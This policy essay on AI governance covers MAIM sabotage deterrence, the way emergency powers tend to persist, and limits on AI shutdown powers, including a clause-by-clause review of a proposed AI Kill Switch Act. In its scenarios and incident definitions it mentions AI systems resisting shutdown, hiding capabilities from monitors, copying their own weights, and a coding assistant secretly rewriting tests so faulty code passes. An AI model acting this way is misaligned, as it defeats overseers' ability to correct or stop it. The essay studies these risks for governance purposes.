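MIRI has since published a more cautious draft. According to its *Summary* (2026), members would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders, but would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce it. The paper that set out this draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), discusses how governments should respond if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%. That chance is ample reason to negotiate a treaty, but it would not meet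 Roscini's test, which requires an attack to be unavoidable.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a strategic argument rather than a legal one. It argues that a state close to building superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so the rivals would disable the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would not try. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would begin with espionage and covert interference and could escalate to physical attacks on data centres, though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think such attacks are probably unnecessary. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist between major powers, not advocating attacks.

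Predicting sabotage is lawful, but Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that states make their readiness to act common knowledge. Article 2(4) prohibits threats of force as well as its use, and the International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. In Resolution 487, the Security Council likewise called on Israel to refrain from threatening further attacks. So if A may not bomb B's laboratory, it may not threaten to do so either. A defender of MAIM could reply that nuclear deterrence has survived similar objections for decades. But a nuclear power can say that it threatens force only in response to an attack, while under MAIM states would threaten a state that has attacked nobody.

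The law is less clear on covert operations. Corn and Jensen think that most cyber operations fall below the threshold of force, even if they cause some disruption. Such operations must still respect the principle of non-intervention, which forbids one state from coercing another on matters the other is free to decide. Corn and Jensen conclude that some carefully limited operations against AI development might break no rule, though they do not advocate them. MAIM would be hard to reconcile with non-intervention, since its purpose is to make rivals give up a project. On the French and African Union view of sovereignty, any unauthorised access would be unlawful, whether or not it was coercive.

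Critics also doubt that the standoff would be stable. States might not recognise a dangerous project in time. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, see a danger of escalation and rate the risk of war as high. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. To reduce these risks, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rivals make the steps of escalation clear so that nobody misreads an incident, allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services, and build large data centres far from cities.

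Past proposals for preventive attacks also give reason for caution. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. No government carried out either idea, both countries acquired nuclear weapons, and the nuclear war that people feared has not happened. Luck may have played a part, but a preventive attack could have started the war it was meant to avert.

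Other strategists would rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. RAND, an American research organisation, proposes an "AGI Rideout" strategy to help the United States withstand AI-enabled threats. Resilience has a legal advantage over sabotage, because A can protect its own hospitals and power grid without breaching any obligation to B.

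### If the strike is a mistake

Suppose A bombs the data centre and then learns that the institute was wrong and the system was harmless. On a strict reading of Article 51, there was no armed attack, so A broke the law however careful it had been. Some lawyers would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake. In 1988 the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for such a mistake, and several other governments seemed to agree. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* also judges a decision to use force by the information available at the time.

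A would find it hard to use this argument, because the case for forgiving mistakes is strongest when there is no time to deliberate. The warship's crew had minutes to decide, whereas a government that has planned a raid for weeks has had time to seek a second opinion.

B has suffered a real armed attack and may defend itself. A reasonable mistake by A is therefore better treated as, at most, an excuse, which might reduce A's responsibility but would leave B free to respond. If the mistake made A's strike lawful, B would have no right to resist, because there is no right of self-defence against a lawful use of force. A might still see B's response as proof that B had been hostile all along, and the two could end up at war, each convinced that it was defending itself.

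A strike can also leave the attacker knowing less than before. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) reports that the June 2025 attacks cut off inspections in Iran, so the IAEA could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. If A bombs one data centre, B has a strong reason to expel the foreign experts who might have found copies of the system in its other data centres.

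## Why do emergency powers outlast the emergencies that created them?

An air strike is over in a day, but a government that takes emergency control of AI companies at home might keep that control for years. In variant 1, officials who seize the developer's servers will eventually have to decide whether the danger has passed. Governments have often put off that decision, sometimes for decades, though others gave up their powers within weeks or hours.

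### Rule by decree in Germany

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president send in troops and suspend seven basic rights when public order was in serious danger. The president had to immediately tell the Reichstag, the national parliament, about any measures taken and cancel those it voted against. The article also called for a statute to settle the details, but parliament never passed one.

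Friedrich Ebert, Weimar Germany's first president, used Article 48 against armed uprisings and then, during the hyperinflation of 1923, for economic measures too. His decrees probably helped the republic survive, and he lifted the 1923 military emergency in February 1924. More harmful use of Article 48 began in July 1930, when the Reichstag rejected Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's budget plans and President Hindenburg enacted them by decree. The Reichstag voted to cancel the decree, so Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new decree. The next election produced no stable majority, and governments came to rely on decrees for ordinary business. By the usual count, the Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930 and five in 1932, while the number of emergency decrees rose from five to 66.

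The decree that suspended basic rights in Germany after the Reichstag fire of February 1933 stayed in force until the country's defeat in 1945. No single emergency had lasted throughout the preceding 14 years of the Weimar Republic. Many of the republic's emergency decrees were short-lived, but each made it more normal to govern without a parliamentary majority.

### Thirty years in Egypt, 21 months in India

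Egypt had spent most of the years since 1967 under emergency rule when Islamist soldiers assassinated President Anwar Sadat on 6 October 1981. The government declared a new emergency at once. Under a 1958 law, police could hold suspects without charge, officials could censor newspapers and ban meetings, and special courts could try civilians. A parliament dominated by the party of Hosni Mubarak, Sadat's successor, kept renewing the emergency. It expired on 31 May 2012, more than a year after protesters forced Mubarak out.

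Egypt's 2014 constitution limited a state of emergency to three months, with one renewal. The government declared one after church bombings in April 2017 and got round the limit by letting each state of emergency expire and then declaring another. It did this until October 2021.

India's Emergency was much shorter. On 12 June 1975 a court voided Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to parliament because of campaign violations. Thirteen days later the president, on her advice, declared an emergency over "internal disturbance". The government censored the press and detained more than 100,000 people. In January 1977 Gandhi called an election, apparently expecting to win. She lost, and the Emergency ended that March. The new parliament amended the constitution to allow a national emergency only for war, external aggression or armed rebellion, and to require both houses to renew it every six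 months.

Gandhi's Emergency is evidence that leaders can abuse emergency powers, but a less famous Indian emergency is better evidence that the powers persist. The government declared it in December 1971 over a war with Pakistan that lasted 13 days, and it was still in force in March 1977.

### How France moved its emergency into ordinary law

France declared a state of emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, during terrorist attacks in Paris that killed 130 people. Parliament extended it six times, and it ended on 1 November 2017. Police carried out more than 4,000 searches without a judge's warrant. The government also used the powers against people who had nothing to do with terrorism, including two dozen climate activists it put under house arrest before a UN climate conference in Paris.

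Two days before the emergency ended, a new law put milder versions of four emergency powers into ordinary law. Officials could set up security zones, close places of worship, restrict suspects' movements and search homes. Under the new versions, for example, a judge had to approve each search, and a suspect could move around their own town instead of staying indoors. Parliament set these powers to expire at the end of 2020, then extended them, and made them permanent in July 2021.

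Critics see this as an emergency that never really ended. A defender could answer that the threat of terrorism had not ended either, and that parliament responded properly to a lasting danger by debating the powers, narrowing them and passing a statute. Both descriptions are fair, because the French powers gained normal authorization, but police and voters had had two years to get used to them by the time parliament considered them.

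### Yearly renewal in the United States

In the early 1970s Senator Charles Mathias discovered that the emergency President Truman declared at the start of the Korean War was still in force. The government was using it to fight in Vietnam, according to Goitein (2024) in *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers*. A Senate committee then found three more outdated emergencies, which the journalist Becky Little lists as Franklin Roosevelt's 1933 bank emergency and two that Richard Nixon had declared.

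Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which made each declaration lapse after a year unless the president renewed it. The Act also required Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, and let the two houses end one by a simple majority without the president's signature.

The Supreme Court removed that last check in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), which held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill and sending it to the president. Congress therefore amended the Act, and a resolution to end an emergency now goes to the president, who can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, a majority that Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, calls "effectively insurmountable". If every senator votes, 34 can keep a president's emergency going even when the other 66 and the whole House want to end it.

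In 2019, both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border but could not override his veto. The six-monthly reviews have not helped, because Congress has "basically never" held them, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. In 2025 House leaders blocked attempts to force votes on Trump's new emergencies, as Goitein recounts.

The number of emergencies in force has grown. *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2019) reported an official count of 30 in February 2019. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026, about 50 of them still in force. Most of the older ones are the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments, companies or individuals, so they affect Americans in daily life far less than Egypt's emergency affected Egyptians.

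The oldest US national emergency still in force dates from 14 November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property after Iranian militants had taken American diplomats hostage. Iran released the hostages in January 1981 under agreements that also created a tribunal in The Hague to settle financial claims. President Trump renewed the emergency for another year on 3 November 2026. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) justifies the renewal on the grounds that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the 1981 agreements are still being implemented.

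The Iran emergency is more than a relic, since the United States and Iran fought a war in 2026 and PBS News' *Iranians feel the pain of the U.S. military blockade, enduring electricity cuts* (2026) describes a blockade that was still in place at the end of November. But the renewal rests on neither the war nor the blockade, and presidents gave almost the same reasons for renewing the emergency in peaceful years. A more practical reason is that some of the rules on Iranian property depend on the 1979 declaration, so a president who ended it would have to find another legal basis for any rules worth keeping.

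### Emergencies that ended

The Brennan Center's list of American emergency declarations is a fairer test of persistence than a list of the longest emergencies, because it includes declarations that ended. In June 2026, 24 of the 56 emergencies that presidents had declared more than ten years earlier were still in force. That is a lot for a power meant for sudden crises, but fewer than half. President George W. Bush ended an emergency over diamonds from Sierra Leone after three years, and President Obama ended one over Liberia after 11, once the civil wars there were over.

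Emergencies at home have often been much shorter.

| Emergency | Began | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Hurricane Katrina | 8 September 2005 | 3 November 2005 | The president revoked it |
| France, urban riots | 8 November 2005 | 4 January 2006 | The government ended it about seven weeks early |
| New Zealand, COVID-19 | 25 March 2020 | 13 May 2020 | The government let it expire |
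| United States, COVID-19 | 13 March 2020 | 10 April 2023 | Congress voted to end it and the president signed |
| Canada, protest blockades | 14 February 2022 | 23 February 2022 | The government revoked it |
| South Korea, martial law | 3 December 2024 | 4 December 2024 | Parliament voted 190 to 0 against it |

In most of these cases, people could see that the crisis was over. The riots in France had stopped and police had cleared the Canadian blockades. The Katrina declaration was also narrow, suspending only a wage rule for federal building contracts in the affected area.

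In South Korea the danger was largely a pretext, and parliament ended martial law about six hours after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it. Troops had entered the parliament building, but enough members got inside to vote, and the constitution required the president to lift martial law if a majority demanded it. Unlike an American president, Yoon could not veto the vote.

Governments can keep similar powers after an emergency officially ends. On the day New Zealand ended its emergency, it brought in a special pandemic law that still let ministers restrict movement and gatherings.

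### What comparative studies have found

In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt note that about nine in ten constitutions contain emergency rules. They scored each constitution by how much its rules favour the executive, based on factors such as who can declare an emergency, who must approve it and which rights the government may suspend. They then used regressions to compare deaths from natural disasters across countries with different scores, controlling for each disaster's severity.

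Bjørnskov and Voigt found more disaster deaths in countries with stronger emergency powers, the opposite of what we would expect if those powers mainly helped governments rescue people. They also found that human rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Their results cannot prove this, because a badly run country may have both a constitution that grants strong emergency powers and poor rescue services. They also studied what governments do with emergency powers rather than how long governments keep them.

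*Autocratization by Decree* (2021), by the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, addresses lasting damage more directly. They followed 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline while under a state of emergency. The baseline risk was fairly small, so most emergencies did no such harm. Causation may also run partly the other way, since democracies already in trouble have more crises and more leaders who want extra powers.

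COVID-19 was an unusual natural experiment because nearly every government faced the same danger at once. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that measures democracy, tracked whether emergency measures broke international standards, for example by having no time limit, sidelining parliament or restricting the media. Its 2021 report found major violations in nine democracies and moderate ones in 23, but most democracies largely kept to the standards. In *Pandemic Backsliding* (2021), Amanda Edgell and colleagues used this data for 144 countries and found no sign that countries that broke the standards had fewer deaths from the virus.

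In *The Bound Executive* (2021), the law professors Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg surveyed the pandemic response in more than 100 countries and found that courts, parliaments and regional governments often restrained national leaders. This finding is evidence against Posner and Vermeule's view that law can do little to restrain the executive in a crisis.

These studies mostly cover the first year or so of the pandemic, so they are less useful for showing which powers survived it. The outcome varied by country. The British parliament put a two-year limit on most of the temporary powers in its Coronavirus Act, and the government let most of those that remained expire in March 2022. Hungary's government ended its pandemic emergency that May, but only after parliament had amended the constitution to allow an emergency over a war in a neighbouring country. The government immediately declared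 one over the war in Ukraine and continued to rule by decree.

### The ratchet and its critics

The American economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known general account of this persistence in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that government grows like a ratchet, a tool that turns in one direction and locks in the other. It expands in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but never all the way back to where it would have been without the crisis, so the next crisis starts from a higher level.

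Part of Higgs's explanation is legal. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 for the First World War, but Roosevelt used it in 1933 to close the country's banks. The other part is ideological, because people who have lived under controls come to accept them. Higgs did not think the ratchet was automatic. He argued that President Grover Cleveland's government resisted pressure to expand during the depression of the 1890s because most political leaders still believed in a small state.

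Posner and Vermeule object that supporters of the ratchet rarely explain why it should turn only one way. If people can get used to controls, they can also get used to freedom again. Americans have more civil liberties today than they had in 1917, despite two world wars and many smaller emergencies. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet adds that societies may learn from their excesses. The US government has apologised for interning Japanese Americans in the Second World War, and it did not repeat mass internment after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

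Spending figures partly support both sides. US federal spending fell from about 41% of national output in 1945 to about 11% in 1948, only slightly above its 1940 level. The army shrank and most price controls ended. But the national emergency Truman declared in 1950 stayed in effect until the 1970s. Armies and price controls cost money and annoy voters, while an unused legal power does little of either. The ratchet therefore seems to describe legal authority better than the size of government or the harshness of its policies.

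### Why governments keep the power

Emergency powers sometimes last because rulers like having them. Mubarak's government found the emergency law useful against its opponents for 30 years. But these powers also persist under leaders who don't want to be dictators, and several mechanisms can cause this.

One reason is that some emergencies have no clear end. Floods and riots end, but President Bush's declaration after the September 2001 attacks cited a "continuing and immediate threat of further attacks", and nobody can say exactly when such a threat is gone. The legal scholar Michael McConnell writes in City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five* that every president since Bush has extended that emergency. In one case, American sanctions ended when a civil war ended, which suggests that a clear end point helps.

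Officials also expect more blame for ending a power too early than for keeping it too long. On 14 July 2016 President François Hollande announced that France's state of emergency would end later that month. That night a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency for six months. Nobody could show that ending it would have made another attack more likely, since it had not prevented this one, but no politician wanted to take the risk. The people harmed by an unnecessary extension are usually fewer and less visible than the victims of an attack.

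Once a power has been in use for some time, offices, budgets and other rules come to depend on it. The clearest American example is the export-control system. Presidents declared six emergencies between 1983 and 2001 to keep it running, and the last was still in force in June 2026, eight years after Congress passed a permanent law. It remained in force partly because a few older sanctions provisions still relied on emergency powers.

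Courts could end emergencies that no longer have a factual basis, but they rarely try. In 1976 India's Supreme Court ruled by four votes to one that people detained during the Emergency could not ask a court to release them. American judges often treat the existence of an emergency as a political question that they should not decide, according to Diamond. In the litigation over Trump's tariffs, a government lawyer argued that the powers applied only to urgent threats but that courts could not examine whether a threat was urgent. The Preamble quotes a judge's reply: "If they're not reviewable, how are they limits?" Judges are more willing to ask whether a statute allows a particular measure, and they struck down the tariffs on that basis, but such a ruling leaves the emergency declaration in place.

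Habit is harder to measure, but the American renewals look routine. AILA's *President Trump Issues Continuation of Multiple National Emergencies* (2026) records that a single notice in January 2026 extended five emergencies. Trump renewed the energy emergency the same day without explanation. In 2018 one of the two Iran emergencies technically lapsed for about two months because the renewal came late, then continued as before. Agamben would regard this as proof that the exception has become normal. The emergencies may also continue simply because nobody in the White House gains anything by reconsidering them every year.

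### Which mechanisms would be stronger for AI?

No government has yet held emergency powers over AI for long, so any answer is an inference from other kinds of emergency. The nearest case gives mixed evidence, because the Commerce Department lifted its June 2026 order against Anthropic after 18 days but kept the right to reimpose it.

An AI emergency would probably have a vaguer end condition than most past emergencies. If the danger is one escaped system, a government could end its powers when investigators have found and deleted every copy, although it could never be quite sure that none was left. If the danger is that somebody might build such a system, there is no natural end. Computing gets cheaper and researchers find more efficient methods, so a project that only a few companies can afford this year may be affordable to many others in five years. A government that wanted to keep the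 risk constant would have to widen its restrictions over time.

Fear of blame should also be stronger with AI, at least while people take the danger seriously. Hollande risked being blamed for another attack, while an official who lifted controls on AI might fear being blamed for millions of deaths.

There would also be strong pressure to lift emergency restrictions on AI. Egypt's detainees had little influence, but AI companies have money, lobbyists and customers who notice when a product disappears. Officials might worry even more about falling behind a rival country, so a government might well end a broad ban on advanced AI early, perhaps too early. A restriction that exempted the government and a few favoured companies would be more likely to last, because the strongest potential opponents would benefit from it.

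Courts would defer more to the government if the evidence were secret. Judges are already reluctant to question a president's claim of an emergency at the border, where journalists can visit and the government publishes monthly figures. With AI, publishing the evidence could help somebody repeat the dangerous behaviour. Anthropic said the June letter did not explain the government's concern. If even the company under restriction does not know what the concern is, outsiders have little chance of showing that the danger has passed.

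Habit might matter less at first, because people would miss tools that they used every day. It could matter more over time, because after ten years of restrictions most people would not know what they were doing without. Anthropic's customers had used Fable for only a few days when the company withdrew it, and nobody outside a laboratory can miss a model that the laboratory never released.

Control over AI differs from most emergency powers mainly because it can be valuable for reasons unrelated to the emergency. Most emergency powers are a burden to use, since a government has to pay for soldiers on the streets and guards in detention camps. But if a state banned advanced AI for everyone else and ran the only permitted system itself, it could use that system to analyse intelligence, design weapons, break into foreign networks and plan its economy. Its lead would grow the longer the ban lasted,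 so its leaders would have a good reason to renew the ban even if they had privately stopped believing in the danger.

This would also weaken the people who might end the ban. Egypt's emergency ended soon after Mubarak's presidency did, because protesters could still fill the streets and soldiers could still refuse to defend him. A government with far better surveillance and fewer human staff would depend less on anyone's cooperation. It might also be the only body able to test whether advanced AI was still dangerous. When parliament considered each year whether to extend the emergency, the agency that ran A's system would supply the evidence, and no outside expert would have a comparable system to check it against.

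## How could emergency powers over AI be limited in advance?

Suppose the government in variant 1 has taken control of a dangerous AI system, and a year later its own agency tells the legislature that the danger has not passed. The legislature would be in a much stronger position if it had already decided how long the power lasts, who must agree to each renewal, and who else may examine the evidence. Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have proposed emergency powers to shut down AI systems, but the main American bill sets no end date for a shutdown order.

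### The case for legislating early

Before an emergency, legislators do not know which company the power will be used against or which party will hold it, so they have a reason to write limits they could accept in either position. Once an emergency begins, frightened legislators may agree to almost anything, and a government that acts without rules set in advance chooses its own limits.

Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* uses the June 2026 order against Anthropic as an example. The government presented its evidence orally and never published a standard for imposing or lifting the order. A statute could have guaranteed the company written notice, time to fix the flaw, deadlines and an appeal. It could also have made officials first try milder steps, which the partial return of Mythos showed were available.

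Maldonado would also require officials to show that the dangerous capability is not already available in foreign models or in open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. If it is, a shutdown mostly pushes users towards models that no American authority can switch off.

Legislators who wait until after a crisis to limit emergency powers may limit them too much. All 50 American governors used sweeping emergency measures against COVID-19. Reason's *The Lockdown Showdown* (2022) reports that in 2021, legislators in 45 states proposed more than 300 measures to limit governors' powers. *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (Schwab, 2026) calls the result a "shortsighted" overcorrection because many legislatures stripped governors of powers that had developed over generations. A state that did this may have trouble responding to the next epidemic, or to an AI system attacking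 its hospitals.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed one of the best-known limits in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an article about terrorism. The executive could declare an emergency alone for about a week, which gives the legislature time to meet. A simple majority could then extend it for about two months. Each further two months would need a larger majority, rising from 60% to 70% and then to 80% for every later renewal. In the US Senate, if all 100 members voted, the numbers would be:

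| Renewal | Votes needed to continue | Votes that would end the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| First | 51 | 50 |
| Second | 60 | 41 |
| Third | 70 | 31 |
| Every later one | 80 | 21 |

Under the National Emergencies Act, by contrast, the hard part is ending an emergency. Ackerman's rule makes continuing it the hard part.

Ackerman would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, and give those committees access to the government's information. In an AI emergency, the committees would need their own technical staff to make use of it.

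Requiring rising majorities does little to limit emergency powers while people are still afraid. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress expanded surveillance powers through the Patriot Act, which passed by 357 votes to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate. Both votes would have met even the 80% requirement.

The opposite problem arises if the danger is real and lasts for years. By the fourth renewal, 21 senators could end controls that the country still needed, and AI companies could focus their lobbying on that small group. Under Ackerman's design, Congress could still pass a permanent law by the ordinary procedure. That seems right for a permanent danger, although France's experience after 2015 shows that ordinary laws can preserve emergency powers.

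A government can also avoid a strict rule by using a looser law. South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless parliament extends it, and requires a 60% majority for the second and later extensions. During the pandemic the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it month by month, and it lasted two years. An AI statute would have the same weakness if officials could use export controls to avoid its limits, so it should state which other powers they may not use for the same purpose.

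### Who declares, who reviews and who pays

The Roman Republic separated the decision to use emergency power from the power itself. A consul named somebody else as dictator, usually at the Senate's request, for at most six months. A modern legislature could similarly require an independent technical panel to confirm that an AI system had escaped before a minister could order a shutdown. If there was no time for that, the minister could act first and the panel could report within a day. The panel would have to include members whose careers don't depend on the government or the AI companies, and there may not be many such people.

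Prompt court review is easier to arrange because American law already has examples. When the attorney general approves emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent, officials must apply to a special court within seven days or stop. The government has to start the case, so the limit works even if the target never finds out. Under aviation law, by contrast, an airline that loses its licence under an emergency order must itself ask for a review. It has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, to decide whether there really is an emergency. The Board must decide within five days, and if it finds no emergency, the order does not take effect while the airline appeals.

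Having to compensate people makes officials consider what a mistake would cost. The US Constitution would not guarantee compensation. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court refused to compensate oil companies for terminals in Manila that the army had destroyed so that advancing Japanese forces could not use them. A statute could promise payment to hospitals and other customers who lose a service through no fault of their own. It could also cover the developer if the alarm was false, but not if the developer's carelessness caused the emergency. The money should come from general funds, because an agency that had to pay from its own budget might hesitate to stop a dangerous system.

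Some supporters of emergency action treat limits like these as a precondition. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, defends a test for courts to use in evaluating emergency measures, but only for established democracies where judges actively review the measures and sunset clauses limit them.

### Rights that survive an emergency

International human rights law sets some limits that a national legislature cannot remove. The main treaty is the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It binds the United States and Britain but not China, which has signed but never ratified it.

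Article 4 of the Covenant lets a government temporarily suspend, or "derogate from", some rights in a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The government must officially proclaim the emergency. It may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, and may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. It must immediately tell the other member states, through the UN Secretary-General, which rights it has suspended and why, and tell them again when the suspension ends.

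Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, some rights stay in force in any emergency, including the right to life, freedom from torture and slavery, and freedom of thought and religion. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, added in 2001 that detained people must still be able to ask a court to decide whether their detention is lawful.

These rules would have little effect on an ordinary shutdown order, because the Covenant protects people, not companies, and does not include a right to property. They would matter if a government went further and, for example, detained engineers who refused to hand over passwords or forbade researchers to publish their work. Many such measures fall under articles of the Covenant that already allow limited restrictions for national security, so a government might never formally derogate. American courts do not directly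 enforce the Covenant, so most limits on emergency powers in the United States would have to come from domestic statutes.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill that Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026 is short enough to assess clause by clause. Congress had not passed it by early December. If both houses don't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it.

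#### Which companies it covers

The bill covers a company if it runs an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, offers that system to outside customers, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The bill exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security would act through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and would have to update these definitions every year.

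CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* objects that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous an AI agent is, because a new laboratory might have an extremely capable model and almost no income. The bill is also unclear about internal models. A prototype that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the Hugging Face attack, so the company could argue that it had not offered "such technology" to anyone.

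#### What counts as an incident

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a system down.
- A system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
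- There is a loss-of-control scenario, which means that a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. One example in the bill is a system that gains access to its own weights without permission.

A system needs its weights to copy itself, so the copying in variant 1 would almost certainly qualify, and the Secretary could act before anyone died.

But the words "has occurred" exclude a danger that experts foresee but that has not begun. If testers warned on Monday that a model would probably escape once its developer released it on Friday, the Secretary could not use this power to stop the release. Although the sponsors cite the June order against Anthropic, the bill would not clearly have covered that case either, since the government's concern was what hackers might do with a jailbreak. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted by the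 Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, described the bill as letting the government act when a system poses a "credible risk" of catastrophe. The draft uses that phrase in its instructions about the shutdown tools companies should build, but not in the power to order a shutdown.

The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people deliberately provoke a system to find its flaws. CyberScoop argues that this leaves out the incidents that alarmed Congress, because the Hugging Face attack began during a test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the sponsors could reply that agents breaking into another company have left it. That reading is more sensible, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company fighting an order would rely on that phrase. A short amendment could settle the question by ending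 the exemption once a system acts outside the test.

The definition is too broad on loss of control, for which it sets no minimum level of harm. A coding assistant that secretly rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. If such an everyday failure counts as an incident, the main protection against an excessive order is the requirement that the response be proportionate.

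#### Orders, appeals and penalties

An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It could suspend one user's account, stop a model from answering anyone or shut the whole system down. The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their agreement. In writing its rules on shutdown tools, the department must consider whether using them could disrupt critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power grids, but the bill does not repeat that duty for individual orders.

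The company would have to obey as soon as practicable, notify its users where it could and preserve the model's weights and records. The preserved material would help investigators judge later whether the shutdown was necessary. The department would then check that the company had complied, and report to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline for doing so.

A company that disagreed would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision, but it does not forbid the court from suspending the order in the meantime, as appeals courts normally can.

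The 48-hour and five-day periods are the same as in aviation law. But an airline appeals to an independent board, whereas an AI company would first appeal to the official who issued the order, which makes the five-day reconsideration a weak check.

A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing, compared with a maximum of $2 million a day for other violations. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, 25 days of the maximum penalty would equal a year's revenue from the system. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the penalty and keep defying the order. The government could also ask a federal court to enforce the order, which would probably worry a large company more.

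The bill has a loophole that excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a late report or a faulty log, but in variant 1 a broken off switch could leave the system copying itself for a month.

#### What the bill leaves out

The bill as introduced sets no expiry date for an order, which would last until the Secretary withdrew it or a court overturned it. It does not specify what the company must prove to restart the model. It offers no compensation for a mistaken shutdown, and it does not stop the government from using export controls again instead of an order.

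It also gives the Secretary authority only over the covered company. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that the organisation able to stop a system may not be its developer. A network provider might have to block an address, or a data-centre operator to disconnect a chip. In variant 1, the order would create a legal duty for the developer but not for the people who control the outside servers. Colgan and colleagues found that current proposals specify who decides more clearly than who carries out the decision.

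### California, Britain and China

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, told a state agency to recommend possible changes to the law by 16 November. One of these was a "kill switch" for frontier models, with independent organisations regularly testing the switch. The order did not itself create a shutdown power.

Under recommendations released on 18 November, companies would have to develop verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, reports that this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.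 That condition makes the state's order a last resort, but it would also delay a shutdown, because officials must first establish that the company is refusing and not just working slowly.

California's proposals would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This danger has not yet begun. The power to cap it is closer to ordinary regulation than to an emergency power, because officials could set the cap publicly and in advance.

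The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go further than the Lieu–Moran bill. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026, reports that the draft would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could find a danger before it became an incident. But most of the measures would not start for 18 months, so they would not help in an emergency next year.

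| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident "has occurred" | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | A model that the regulator considers dangerous |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Duration of an order | No expiry | No limit in the governor's summary | No limit in Transformer's account |
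| Review | The same department, then the D.C. Circuit | None in the governor's summary | None in Transformer's account |
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced in the House | Awaiting legislation | Not yet introduced |

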